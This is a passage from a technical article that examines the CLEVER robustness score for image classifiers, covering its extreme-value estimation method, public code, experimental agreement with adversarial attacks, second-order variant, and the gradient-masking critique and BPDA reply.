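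In the example, m is 6 and h is 2 everywhere, so the second-order bound is 1.12 for any larger R. This is slightly better than the best first-order bound and more than twice the first-order bound for R = 5. The evaluator still has to estimate h by sampling, just as the original version requires an estimate of L. Weng and colleagues tried the second-order version only in the l2 norm, where neither version was consistently better.

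### Why the largest sampled gradient is not enough

Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients in a network, gives the gradient of the margin at any single point. Finding the largest gradient in a whole ball is much harder, because the ball has too many dimensions to search exhaustively. An MNIST picture has 784 features, a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072, and the ImageNet pictures in Weng and colleagues' experiments had 150,528.

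A simple way to estimate L is to compute the gradient at many random points and keep the largest norm. This estimate can never exceed L, but there is no direct way to tell how far below L it is. Suppose that L is 4. If the gradient norms at random points are spread evenly between 0 and 4, the largest of 1,024 samples will be about 3.996 on average. But if large norms are rare, and the share of points with a norm above y is (1 − y/4)²⁰, the largest of 1,024 samples is typically about 1.2. Even with 512,000 samples, the largest is typically only about 1.9, less than half of L.

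Weng and colleagues therefore turned to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a dataset. Hydrologists use it to estimate the size of floods so rare that their records may not contain one. CLEVER similarly extrapolates from the largest gradients in the sample to the largest in the ball.

### The extreme value theorem

The central result is the Fisher-Tippett-Gnedenko theorem, which describes the largest of n independent samples from one distribution. This maximum varies from one set of samples to the next, so it has a distribution of its own, which usually shifts and changes in width as n grows. If the distribution settles into a fixed shape after correcting for the shift and the change in width, and does not collapse to a single value, the shape must belong to one of three families.

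The extreme value theorem is to maxima roughly what the central limit theorem is to averages. The average of many samples approaches a bell curve for almost any starting distribution, and the distribution of the maximum similarly depends little on the details of the starting distribution. But unlike the central limit theorem, which guarantees a bell curve whenever the variance is finite, the extreme value theorem does not guarantee that the distribution of the maximum approaches any fixed shape.

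| Family | Share of maxima at or below y | Upper limit | A distribution that leads to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | exp(−e^(−(y − a)/b)) | None | Normal |
| Fréchet | exp(−((y − a)/b)^(−c)), for y above a | None | Cauchy, which has very frequent extreme values |
| Reverse Weibull | exp(−((a − y)/b)^c), for y below a | a | Uniform |

Here a is the location, b the scale and c the shape. In the reverse Weibull family, the location a is the upper end point, which no maximum can exceed.

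In the example with rare large norms, the chance that all 1,024 samples are at or below y is (1 − (1 − y/4)²⁰)^1024, which is very close to exp(−1024·(1 − y/4)²⁰) over the range where the maxima fall. This is a reverse Weibull distribution with a = 4, b = 2.83 and c = 20. The maxima cluster around 1.2, but the location parameter a is exactly L. If a could be recovered from the shape of that cluster, it would give L even though no sampled gradient norm was near L.

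Within the ball, a network's gradient norm has an upper limit, L. This rules out the Fréchet family, which arises only from distributions without an upper limit. Of the other two families, only the reverse Weibull has a finite end point, which Weng and colleagues use as their estimate of L. Their argument is suggestive but incomplete, because the maxima of a bounded quantity can also follow a Gumbel distribution if values close to the limit are rare enough. They supported their choice by testing how well the reverse Weibull fits the sampled maxima, but a good fit is weaker evidence about the end point, which may lie far above those maxima.

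### From slopes to gradients

*Estimation of the Lipschitz constant of a function* (Wood and Zhang, 1996) had already used extreme value theory to estimate the Lipschitz constant of a function with one variable. The method takes pairs of random points, divides the difference in the function's value by the distance between the points, and fits an extreme value distribution to the largest of these slopes. Weng and colleagues instead sample the norm of the gradient at single points.

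With one variable the two methods are nearly equivalent, because the slope between two nearby points is almost the same as the gradient, but with hundreds of variables they give very different results. Suppose a margin on MNIST pictures is linear with a gradient of length 4, so L is 4 everywhere. The gradient's norm is then 4 at the first point sampled. The slope between two random points measures only the part of the gradient along the line joining them, and in 784 dimensions two random directions are almost always close to a right angle. The typical slope is therefore about 4/√784, or 0.14, and the steepest among a quarter of a million pairs would be only about 0.7. With a margin of 2, that slope gives a distance of about 3 instead of 0.5. This probably explains why the slope method gave scores far above the attack distances when Weng and colleagues tried it on neural networks.

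### The algorithm

An evaluator computes the CLEVER score for one input and one target class in the following steps. The numbers are the ones Weng and colleagues used in all their main experiments.

1. Compute the margin g(x0) of the predicted class over the target class.
2. Draw 1,024 points at random from the ball of radius R = 5 around the input.
3. At each point, compute the gradient of the margin by backpropagation, and take its dual norm.
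4. Keep only the largest of the 1,024 norms.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 500 of these maxima.
6. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the a, b and c that make the observed values most probable.
7. Use the location a as the estimate of L, and report the smaller of g(x0)/a and 5.

For the untargeted score, the evaluator repeats the procedure for every rival class and reports the smallest result.

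With a margin of 2 and a fitted location of 4, the score is 2/4 = 0.5. With a margin of 30 and the same location, the division gives 7.5, which the cap reduces to 5. If pixels range from 0 to 1, the cap has no effect in the l-infinity norm because no pixel can change by more than 1.

Step 1 uses the network's raw class scores, not the softmax probabilities, so defensive distillation does not change the CLEVER score just by inflating the raw scores.

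Most of the points sampled in step 2 lie far from the input, because nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface in a space with hundreds of dimensions. For MNIST, fewer than 1 in 2,000 points drawn uniformly from a ball of radius 5 lie within 4.95 of the centre. Attacks on ordinary MNIST networks find adversarial examples at l2 distances of around 1.4, so uniform sampling provides very little information about the gradients between the input and its nearest decision boundary. Sampling the whole ball is consistent with the theorem, since the true L covers the whole ball, but the samples may miss a steep region near the input altogether.

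### What the public code does

The public code departs from the published algorithm in several ways that can affect the score. The program that collects the gradients, *estimate_gradient_norm.py* (Weng and Zhang, 2017), draws the l2 length of each random change uniformly between 0 and about 3, instead of drawing points uniformly from a ball of radius 5. As a result, many more of the points are close to the input. The program also clips pixels that leave the valid range. Clipping is consistent with the theory, because Hein and Andriushchenko note that the maximum need only cover valid images, but it makes the points no longer uniform in the ball.

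The program records the l1, l2 and l-infinity norms of each gradient, so it can compute scores for all three norms from one set of points. Strictly, each score needs points from a ball in its own norm. An l2 ball of radius 3 around an MNIST picture contains every change with an l-infinity norm up to 3/28, or about 0.11, but only some of the larger ones. If the points come from that ball, the theorem does not support an l-infinity score above 0.11, even with a perfect estimate of L.

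A second program, Weng and Zhang's *clever.py* (2017), carries out the fit. It reverses the sign of the maxima because the statistics library it uses fits the ordinary Weibull distribution, which has a lower end point instead of an upper one. Weng and Zhang found that the procedure can give a bad fit if its starting shape parameter is too far from the true value, so the program tries seven starting values, ranging from 0.1 to 100, and keeps the fit that best matches the observed maxima on a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test.

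The fit can also produce extremely large parameters. To prevent this, the program adds a penalty of 0.01c², where c is the shape parameter. The penalty is 0.01 for c = 1, 4 for c = 20 and 100 for c = 100, so it hardly affects fits with small shapes but discourages very large ones. For maxima with a given spread, a smaller shape corresponds to an end point closer to the data, so the penalty tends to lower the estimate of L when the true shape is large.

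If all seven fits are very poor, the program uses the largest sampled gradient norm instead of extrapolating. That norm can be far below L, as the example with rare large norms showed. The program also divides the margin by the estimate without applying the cap, so a user has to compare the result with the sampling radius separately.

### A worked example and the cost

Huan Zhang's code repository, *CLEVER* (under the account huanzhang12), includes an example with a 50-layer network and one ImageNet picture of a bustard. The example uses 100 batches of 512 points, which requires about a tenth as many gradients as the published settings.

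| Target class | How the class was chosen | l2 CLEVER score |
|---|---|---|
| Ptarmigan | Second-highest probability | 0.13 |
| Pay-phone | At random | 0.61 |
| Chickadee | Lowest probability | 0.64 |

The scores suggest that turning the bustard into a ptarmigan takes a much smaller change than turning it into a pay-phone. The Carlini-Wagner attack gave the same order for the three classes. Scores can vary slightly between runs because the points are random.

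The published settings require 500 × 1,024 = 512,000 gradients for each picture and target. That is nearly ten times as many as the Carlini-Wagner attack needed in Rony and colleagues' MNIST tests. Weng and colleagues timed one batch of 1,024 points on a single GTX 1080 Ti graphics card. The other columns show their times multiplied by the number of batches.

| Network | One batch | 50 batches | 500 batches |
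|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 2.9 seconds | 2.4 minutes | 24 minutes |
| ResNet-50 | 5.0 seconds | 4.2 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Inception-v3 | 8.9 seconds | 7.4 minutes | 74 minutes |

These times are practical for a few pictures and targets, whereas exact verification was infeasible on networks of this size. An untargeted score for one picture on Inception-v3 would take more than seven weeks, because ImageNet's thousand classes would require 999 runs of 74 minutes each. A rough substitute, suggested in the repository's notes, is the score for the class with the second-highest probability, which is usually one of the easiest to reach. If another class has a lower score, this substitute overstates the untargeted score.

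Using fewer batches reduces the computation. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 were usually enough for a reasonably accurate score, and they advise starting with a small number and doubling it until the score stops changing much. This shows whether the estimate has stabilized, but not whether it is close to L. In the example with rare large norms, doubling the sample from 512,000 to 1,024,000 points raises the largest sampled norm by only about 4%, which leaves it at less than half the true value. A fitted end point can be just as stable and inaccurate if the distribution near L differs from the one the fit assumes.

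### Why a low estimate of L overstates robustness

The margin is known exactly, so the main risk is in estimating L. Suppose the margin is 2 and the true L is 4. The safe radius is then 2/4 = 0.5. If the samples miss the part of the ball where the gradient is largest and the fit estimates L as 2.5, the score is 2/2.5 = 0.8.

| Estimate of L | CLEVER score | Compared with the safe radius of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
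| 5 | 0.4 | Too cautious, but still a valid lower bound |
| 4 | 0.5 | Equal |
| 2.5 | 0.8 | 60% too high |

The true L doesn't rule out an adversarial example at a distance of 0.6, but an evaluator who treated 0.8 as a lower bound would conclude that none exists there. Overestimating L only makes the bound too cautious, whereas underestimating it removes the guarantee. Random sampling tends to underestimate L, because it can miss steep places but can't find a gradient larger than L, so the fit has to make up the whole difference. If the gradient norms follow the distribution with rare large values and the program falls back on the largest of its 512,000 samples, the score is about 1.0, twice the safe radius.

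A score above the safe radius may still be below the minimal adversarial distance, because the bound is often too conservative. For the margin x² − 1 at x = 3 and R = 5, L is 16 and the bound is 0.5, but the nearest boundary is 2 away. The estimate of L could be as low as 4, a quarter of the true value, before the score exceeded the minimal distance. A CLEVER score below every attack distance is therefore weak evidence that the estimate of L is sound. But if an attack finds an adversarial example inside the sampling ball at a distance smaller than the CLEVER score, the estimate of L must have been too low.

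## Did CLEVER agree with attacks in its authors' own experiments?

Weng and colleagues compared CLEVER scores with attack distances on 11 networks. MNIST and CIFAR-10 each had four: a network with one hidden layer (an MLP), a seven-layer convolutional network (a CNN), and two copies of the CNN with a defence added. One copy used defensive distillation, and the other used bounded ReLUs, which stop increasing once their output reaches an upper limit. The remaining three were public ImageNet networks.

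They used 500 test images for each MNIST and CIFAR-10 network and 100 for each ImageNet network, and skipped any that the network misclassified. For each image they chose three target classes: the least likely class, a random class and the runner-up, which has the second-highest probability. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they also computed untargeted scores for 100 images.

The upper bounds came from the Carlini-Wagner attack, run for 1,000 or 2,000 iterations, and the iterative fast gradient sign method, which takes many small steps instead of one large one. Weng and colleagues ran the gradient sign method at eight perturbation sizes from 0.01 to 1 and kept the smallest l-infinity distance for each image. Both attacks succeeded on every image, although the distilled networks needed up to 500 iterations of the gradient sign method instead of 50. The minimum size of 0.01 probably kept this method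 from finding smaller distances, since its l-infinity averages on ImageNet all lie between 0.010 and 0.015, while Carlini-Wagner reached 0.006 on one network.

### Average scores and rankings

The table gives average l2 results for two of the three kinds of target.

| Network | Carlini-Wagner, random target | CLEVER, random target | Carlini-Wagner, runner-up | CLEVER, runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
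| MNIST, MLP | 1.833 | 1.432 | 1.128 | 1.383 |
| MNIST, CNN | 2.005 | 1.227 | 1.504 | 0.987 |
| MNIST, distilled | 2.240 | 1.340 | 1.542 | 1.330 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | 1.923 | 2.565 | 1.404 | 1.583 |
| CIFAR-10, MLP | 0.673 | 0.597 | 0.262 | 0.599 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN | 0.372 | 0.146 | 0.188 | 0.123 |
| CIFAR-10, distilled | 0.624 | 0.307 | 0.296 | 0.220 |
| CIFAR-10, bounded ReLU | 0.303 | 0.103 | 0.152 | 0.052 |
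| Inception-v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 | 0.287 | 0.234 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 | 0.212 | 0.134 |
| MobileNet | 0.603 | 0.439 | 0.190 | 0.144 |

The experiments covered 11 networks with three targets each, which gives 33 comparisons in each norm. In l2, the average CLEVER score was below the average Carlini-Wagner distance in 28 of them. In l-infinity, it was below the average distances from both attacks in 32. The exception was the CIFAR-10 MLP with the runner-up target, where the average score was 0.014 and the gradient sign attack's average distance was 0.013.

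Staying below the attack distance is an easy test, because a score of zero would always pass. A useful score should also rank networks and targets in roughly the right order. On the three ImageNet networks, CLEVER ranked the targets as the Carlini-Wagner attack did, with the runner-up class easiest to reach and the least likely class hardest. But for random targets, ResNet-50 was the most robust under the attack, followed by MobileNet and then Inception-v3, while CLEVER gave the opposite order. The attack distances were close together, so this reversal alone is weak evidence against CLEVER, but the two network orders did not fully match for either of the other targets.

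On the two MLPs, the scores hardly depended on the target. On CIFAR-10, the average attack distance fell from 1.123 for the least likely class to 0.262 for the runner-up, while the average score fell only from 0.620 to 0.599. This is odd, because the margin over the least likely class is always larger than the margin over the runner-up. The estimates of the Lipschitz constant must have changed by almost the same proportion as the margins.

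In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), several of the same researchers made a similar comparison on 18 ImageNet networks. They fitted lines to the six networks with the best combinations of accuracy and robustness. Attack distances and CLEVER scores both fell as accuracy rose, but by different proportions. From the least to the most accurate of the six, the fitted CLEVER score fell by about half and the fitted Carlini-Wagner distance by at least three quarters.

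Part of that agreement may come from the scaling. The networks take images of different sizes, so the researchers divided l2 distances by the number of pixels, and the scores appear to be on the same scale. But if every pixel changes by the same amount, the l2 norm grows only with the square root of the number of pixels. Dividing by the full number therefore makes networks with larger inputs, which are often the more accurate ones, look less robust on both measures.

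### Images on which the bound failed

In five of the 33 l2 cases, the average score was above the average attack distance. Two of these were the MLPs with the runner-up target, and the other three were the MNIST network with bounded ReLUs, for all three targets. On that network, the difference was largest for the least likely class, with an average score of 3.312 and an average attack distance of 2.349.

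If the average CLEVER score exceeds the average attack distance, that proves at least one score was not a valid lower bound. A valid lower bound cannot exceed the attack distance for the same image, so if every score were valid, the average score could not exceed the average distance. The argument applies here because Weng and colleagues used the same images for both averages and every attack succeeded.

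The averages also show that the failures on the bounded-ReLU network affected many images. Because of the cap, no score can exceed an attack distance by more than 5. For the least likely class, scores exceeded attack distances by 0.963 on average, so at least 0.963/5, or 19%, of the images must have had a score above the attack distance. This assumes that Weng and colleagues applied the cap to every image, as their algorithm specifies. The true share was probably much higher, since most failures would exceed the attack distance by far less than 5.

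The average CLEVER score can also look normal when the score fails on some images. For the ImageNet networks, Weng and colleagues counted the images whose l2 CLEVER score was above the Carlini-Wagner distance.

| Network | Least likely | Random | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 25% | 23% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| MobileNet | 4% | 2% | 0% |

On Inception-v3, the average score was below the average attack distance for every target, but on 15% to 25% of the images the score exceeded the attack distance and so failed as a lower bound. Weng and colleagues note that the scores on those images were usually only slightly too high. The true failure rates could be higher, because a stronger attack might find adversarial examples at distances below more of the scores.

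They found no failures on these networks in l-infinity, or in l2 against the gradient sign attack. Those attack distances were on average at least about three times the scores, so an estimate could be far too high and still pass.

The untargeted averages for MNIST and CIFAR-10 were also all below the attack distances. But an untargeted score is the smallest of nine scores, one for each target class, so it can be low even when the other eight are too high. On the CIFAR-10 MLP, the untargeted score averaged 0.219 and the score for the runner-up class alone averaged 0.599, although the corresponding attack distances were almost equal, at 0.253 and 0.262.

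### Does the gap say anything about the attack?

Weng and colleagues also used the gap between the two numbers to judge the attack. The gap in l2 was small and positive for most of the ImageNet images, and Weng and colleagues took this as a sign that the Carlini-Wagner attack was close to optimal. They suggested that a large gap may mean a better attack exists.

The first inference would be sound if the score were a certified lower bound. With a bound of 0.466 and an attack distance of 0.595, the minimal adversarial distance would lie between the two, so the attack distance could be at most 28% too large. But if 0.466 is only an estimate, the minimal distance could be 0.3, and the attack distance would be almost twice that. Goodfellow (2018) writes in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Of the three ImageNet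 networks, Inception-v3 had average scores closest to the attack distances, but it also had by far the most failures. Its small gap could come from scores that are too high as easily as from a strong attack.

A large gap between a lower bound and an attack distance is ambiguous even when the bound is certified, as the exact distances from mixed-integer programming showed. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), by several of CLEVER's developers, includes a direct test on two MNIST networks with only 20 neurons per layer, small enough for Reluplex to compute exact l-infinity distances. On the smaller network with random targets, the exact distance averaged 0.078, the CLEVER score 0.043 and the Carlini-Wagner distance 0.081. Across both networks and all three targets, the average scores were 43% to 47% below the exact distances, while the attack distances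 were only 4% to 19% above them. An evaluator who saw only the scores and attack distances would have found the attack distances to be about twice the scores and might have looked for a much better attack, although none existed.

Reluplex did not provide exact l2 distances, but the researchers computed certified lower bounds on them. In four of six cases, the CLEVER score was on average lower, and therefore more cautious, than the best certified bound.

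On larger networks, the certified bounds are too loose to test CLEVER in this way. *CNN-Cert* (2018) presents a method for certifying convolutional networks and compares it with CLEVER and attacks. On LeNet, a small MNIST network, the average l2 values were 0.065 for the certified bound, 1.26 for CLEVER and 5.13 for the attack. Any score between 0.065 and 5.13, a nearly eightyfold range, would be consistent with the averages for the bound and the attack.

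In one of the original experiments, a large gap between the CLEVER score and the attack distance did correspond to a weak attack. On the distilled CIFAR-10 network with the least likely target, the average l2 score was 0.347 and the average Carlini-Wagner distance was 2.065. The gradient sign attack achieved a smaller average distance, 1.540, even though Weng and colleagues had tuned it for l-infinity. The Carlini-Wagner attack had therefore missed closer adversarial examples for at least some images. But 1.540 is still more than four times the score, and the data do not show how much of the remaining gap a better attack could close.

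### Distilled and bounded-ReLU networks

CLEVER scores rose with defensive distillation on both datasets, in both norms and for all three targets. The Carlini-Wagner l2 distances rose too, so the higher scores are consistent with that attack, even though other researchers had already shown that distillation adds little robustness. For random targets, the distances increased by 12% on MNIST and 68% on CIFAR-10, while the scores increased by 9% and 110%.

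The l-infinity results are less consistent. The table gives averages for random targets.

| Network | MNIST, gradient sign attack | MNIST, CLEVER | CIFAR-10, gradient sign attack | CIFAR-10, CLEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN without a defence | 0.264 | 0.088 | 0.023 | 0.005 |
| Distilled | 0.238 | 0.091 | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| Bounded ReLU | 0.238 | 0.187 | 0.022 | 0.003 |

On MNIST, distillation lowered the l-infinity attack distances and slightly raised the CLEVER scores. The pattern was the same for the other two targets and for the Carlini-Wagner attack. This does not show which measure was right, because the attacks may have been less effective on the undefended network.

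The certified bounds offer some support for CLEVER here. In "Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks", distillation raised the average l-infinity bound for a three-layer MNIST network from 0.022 to 0.038 with random targets, and adversarial training raised it to 0.173. A higher lower bound rules out adversarial examples at distances where the earlier bound could not, though it does not prove that the minimal distance increased. These were fully connected networks, not the CNNs from the CLEVER experiments.

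The bounded-ReLU results on MNIST are harder to defend. For random targets, the l2 score more than doubled, from 1.227 to 2.565, while the Carlini-Wagner distance fell by 4%. In l-infinity, the score also doubled, and the attack distance fell by 10%. Weng and colleagues concluded from the higher scores that the defence had made the network more resilient, but the reversed averages show that many of those scores were wrong. On CIFAR-10, the scores and the Carlini-Wagner distances fell, and they judged bounded ReLUs ineffective there.

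Carlini and Wagner had already given reason to doubt this defence. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017), they used an existing attack without modification against a method that combined bounded ReLUs with training on noisy images, and it succeeded every time.

The bounded-ReLU network for MNIST was also the one network on which the number of batches clearly affected the score.

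### Second-order CLEVER

Weng and colleagues derived second-order CLEVER, which combines the slope at the input with the greatest curvature in the ball, from an expansion of the margin around the input,

g(x0 + δ) = g(x0) + ∇g(x0)·δ + ½ δᵀH(x0 + sδ)δ, for some s between 0 and 1,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. Let m be the dual norm of the gradient at the input, and h the largest norm of the Hessian in the ball. The second term can then lower the margin by at most m‖δ‖_p, and the third by at most ½h‖δ‖_p². These two limits give the second-order bound, with the usual cap:

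min( (−m + √(m² + 2h·g(x0))) / h, R ).

In l2, the norm of the Hessian is the function's greatest curvature in any direction. Power iteration computes this norm at a single point by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the Hessian until the vector lines up with the direction of greatest curvature. Weng and colleagues ran power iteration at random points in the ball and estimated h with the same extreme-value method as before.

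Ignoring the cap, the second-order bound is larger than the first-order bound g(x0)/L when

h < 2L(L − m) / g(x0).

Low curvature therefore helps the second-order bound, and so does a much steeper slope elsewhere in the ball than at the input. If the slope is steepest at the input, L equals m and the second-order bound can't be larger. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) likewise proves that a curvature-based certificate covers a larger radius than a slope-based one when the curvature is small enough.

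The printed theorem mistakenly defines m with the p-norm of the gradient, whereas the proof uses the dual norm q. In the cat-and-dog example, the margin is 1.4 and the gradient is (3, 4). For l-infinity changes, the dual norm is 7, so the bound approaches the exact distance of 0.2 as the curvature approaches zero. With the p-norm of 4, the bound would approach 0.35, and at that distance the label can already have changed. The two norms are the same in l2, the only case Weng and colleagues tested, so the mistake does not affect their results.

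They compared the two versions on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with 72.6% accuracy and tanh activations, which are twice differentiable. Each estimate used 100 batches of 200 points, far fewer than in the original experiments.

| Target | First-order score | Second-order score | Images with a higher second-order score | Carlini-Wagner distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least likely | 0.057 | 0.051 | 46% | 0.310 |
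| Random | 0.049 | 0.036 | 24% | 0.264 |
| Runner-up | 0.024 | 0.026 | 82% | 0.101 |

The second-order version raised the average score only for the runner-up class, and only by about 8%. It gave a higher score on 82% of images, by an average of 58%, but on the other 18% the first-order score was higher by an average of 77%. For random targets, the second-order average was about a quarter lower than the first-order average. For both versions, all the averages were only about a seventh to a quarter of the attack distances, which are the upper bound.

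Weng and colleagues suggest that the second-order version is probably more accurate for the images where it gives a higher score. That would follow if both scores were valid lower bounds, since the larger would then be closer to the minimal distance. But a score can also be higher because the sampling underestimated the curvature.

Later work replaced the sampled curvature with a proven limit. In *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Singla and Feizi (2020) derived an upper bound on a network's curvature and used it to certify l2 distances. They also penalised high curvature during training, which increased certified robust accuracy. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) adds a limit on how fast the curvature can change. It combines the bounds based on slope, curvature and change in curvature into one certificate at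 least as tight as each of them. Choosing the tightest bound is safe when all of them are proven, but the two CLEVER scores are only estimates, so choosing the higher one would favour whichever had missed more of the steep or curved regions.

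## Can CLEVER be fooled by a model that hides its gradients?

CLEVER does not use attacks, but it depends on the network's gradients, as most attacks do. In April 2018, Goodfellow argued that gradient masking, which causes attacks to overestimate minimal adversarial distances, also makes CLEVER scores too high. CLEVER's developers published a reply later that year.

### The staircase counterexample

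Goodfellow's counterexample puts a staircase function in front of an undefended network. The function rounds each pixel x up to the next of c evenly spaced levels,

h(x) = ceil(cx)/c,

where ceil means rounding up to a whole number. With c = 255 this hardly affects how the network classifies pictures, because ordinary image files already store brightness in steps of 1/255. But the staircase is flat between its jumps, so the gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps themselves, and a random point almost never falls exactly on a jump. All 512,000 sampled gradients are then zero, as they would be for a network whose output never changes. With L estimated as zero, the margin divided by L is infinite, and the score goes to its cap of 5.

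The cat-and-dog classifier shows how wrong such a score can be. Its l2 CLEVER score equals its exact distance, 0.28. If the classifier first rounds each feature to the nearest tenth, the score rises almost eighteenfold, to 5. But lowering x1 by slightly more than 0.05 and x2 by slightly more than 0.25 makes them round to 0.4 and 0.2. The cat score is then 2.0, and the label changes to "dog". This change has length about 0.255, so rounding has made the classifier slightly easier to fool in l2.

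Goodfellow acknowledged that CLEVER applies only to functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, and a function that jumps has none. He therefore replaced each jump in the example with a steep, straight ramp, which makes the constant finite. As the ramps get narrower, the chance that any of a fixed number of samples lands on a ramp approaches zero.

### How narrow the ramps have to be

Goodfellow gives no figures for a realistic number of samples, but they are easy to work out. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, so 512,000 random points contain about 1.57 billion of them. In an l2 ball of radius 5, a typical value moves by about 0.09, or 23 steps of the staircase, so it is about equally likely to land anywhere on a step. If ramps fill a share w of each step, the chance that every sampled value misses them is

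(1 − w)^(1.57 billion) ≈ e^(−1.57 billion × w).

This chance is 37% when ramps fill one part in 1.57 billion of each step, 50% at one part in 2.3 billion, and 95% at one part in 31 billion.

The ramps in Goodfellow's own illustration are far wider, at one-fifth of a step. A single pixel value then has an 80% chance of landing on a flat part, but the chance that all 3,072 do is about 10⁻²⁹⁸. Practically every sample would have many pixels on ramps, where the slope is five times as steep as without the staircase because the function rises a whole step in a fifth of the width.

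Suppose the margin is 2 and the network's own gradient has length 4, spread evenly over all the pixel values. Without a staircase, the score is 0.5. The table shows roughly what happens with ramps of different widths if we use the largest sampled gradient norm as the estimate of L.

| Share of each step filled by ramps | Sampled points with a pixel on a ramp | Estimate of L | l2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
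| 1 in 5 | Practically all | 9.7 | 0.21 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 270 | 0.007 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.3% | 100,000 | 0.00002 |
| 1 in 100 billion | Probably none | 0 | 5 (the cap) |

Narrowing the ramps lowers the score until the samples miss all of them, and then the score jumps to the cap. The ramps in the illustration would therefore make the score too low.

Ramps narrow enough for the samples to miss would be less than 2 × 10⁻¹² wide. Networks usually run on 32-bit numbers, which are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart for a bright pixel, so an input would rarely fall on such a ramp. On a real machine, the ramp version therefore behaves the same as the exact staircase. Goodfellow's objection holds in the mathematical limit and for exact rounding. Exact rounding falls outside CLEVER's theorem, but it matters in practice because several published defences round or compress their inputs.

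### Finite precision and saturated units

Goodfellow also argued that CLEVER's assumptions never hold on a computer. Computers store numbers with a limited number of bits, so the output of any non-constant function changes in tiny jumps. Strictly speaking, a function with jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant.

In the notes to the public code, huanzhang12 calls this argument incorrect and Goodfellow's comments "inappropriate and not applicable". The code computes gradients by automatic differentiation, which applies the rules of calculus to each operation in the network. For the function 3x, this gives a slope of 3 however coarsely the computer rounds the output. The tiny jumps from rounding would matter if CLEVER estimated the slope by comparing the outputs at two very close points, but it doesn't. Goodfellow is right that the theorem's condition strictly fails, but ordinary rounding errors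 have almost no effect on the sampled gradients.

Goodfellow's example of saturated units is harder to dismiss. A sigmoid unit maps its input to a value s between 0 and 1, and its slope is s(1 − s). When the input is above about 17, 32-bit arithmetic rounds s to exactly 1, so automatic differentiation computes a slope of exactly zero. Goodfellow notes that saturated sigmoids had already interfered with attack-based tests of defences.

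In "On Extensions of CLEVER", Weng and colleagues answer that CLEVER avoids saturation because it uses the raw class scores, or logits. This is true of saturation in the final softmax, which was the problem with defensive distillation. But Goodfellow wrote about sigmoid units "in the network", which includes the earlier layers, and using the logits does not prevent saturation there.

Goodfellow's broader complaint was that a user who gets a high CLEVER score can't tell whether the network is robust or the method has failed. With an exact staircase, a user who looked at the sampled gradients would notice that they were all zero. However, if only some of the units saturate, the gradients may be small but nonzero, and could easily be mistaken for those of a smooth network.

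### BPDA applied to CLEVER

Weng and colleagues gave two more answers. One was that CLEVER samples gradients at many random points, so masking confined to the area right around a picture is unlikely to fool it. This is plausible for local masking but does not help with a staircase function, which is flat almost everywhere.

The other was BPDA, which uses a smooth stand-in for a masking step. They added it to the public code in August 2018. For each random point x in the ball, the program applies the transformation to get h(x), then computes the gradient of the rest of the network at h(x) and records its norm. This treats the transformation as if it passed every change through unaltered. The justification is that h(x) is usually close to x.

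They tested this on a 121-layer DenseNet for ImageNet. They drew 100 random pictures, skipped those the network misclassified, and used 200 batches of 1,024 points. One transformation reduced each colour value from 8 bits to 3 by setting the lower bits to zero, and the other was JPEG compression at 75% quality. The table gives average l2 values.

| Target class | CLEVER, no transformation | CLEVER, 3-bit colour | CLEVER, JPEG | Carlini-Wagner distance |
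|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.115 | 0.206 |
| Random | 0.356 | 0.262 | 0.278 | 0.528 |
| Least likely | 0.447 | 0.347 | 0.363 | 0.661 |

With BPDA, the scores fell by 19% to 28% for both transformations, and Weng and colleagues concluded that neither had made the network more robust. The reason for the fall is unclear, but it may be that the network is less sure of its answer on a degraded picture.

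BPDA keeps the score from reaching the cap. But the experiment could hardly have shown a gain in robustness, because BPDA computes gradients as if the transformation did nothing. In the cat-and-dog example, rounding raises the minimal l-infinity distance from 0.2 to 0.25, but the score with BPDA stays at 0.2.

The score with BPDA can also be too high. In the same example, the l2 score stays at 0.28, although the rounded classifier has an adversarial example at a distance of about 0.255. L is exactly right for the classifier without rounding, but with rounding, a very small change can make a feature near the edge of its level jump to the next one, and BPDA leaves out that jump. The score therefore no longer estimates a valid lower bound for the full model.

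The approximation is also rough for 3-bit colour. Setting the lower bits to zero darkens each value by up to 31/255. If the reductions are evenly distributed over that range, the total l2 change across a picture's 150,528 values is about 27. This is more than 100 times the average attack distance for the runner-up class, even though the rounded picture may look similar to the original.

Weng and colleagues did not report scores without BPDA, which would have shown how badly masking affects CLEVER in practice. They also gave only one set of attack distances, apparently for the untransformed network, so we can't tell whether the new scores were below the attack distances for the transformed networks.

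### Was it a black-box objection?

Weng and colleagues say Goodfellow's concern is about the black-box setting, where an evaluator sees only a model's outputs and has to estimate gradients by comparing the outputs at nearby points. They say CLEVER is a white-box tool for network designers, who know how their model processes its input.

This description does not match the original objection. Goodfellow does not mention black-box testing, and the staircase's gradient is zero by the rules of calculus, even for someone with full access to the model. If the problem arose only in black-box tests, white-box users would not need BPDA. The description fits the finite-precision argument better, since tiny rounding jumps matter when an evaluator compares nearby outputs.

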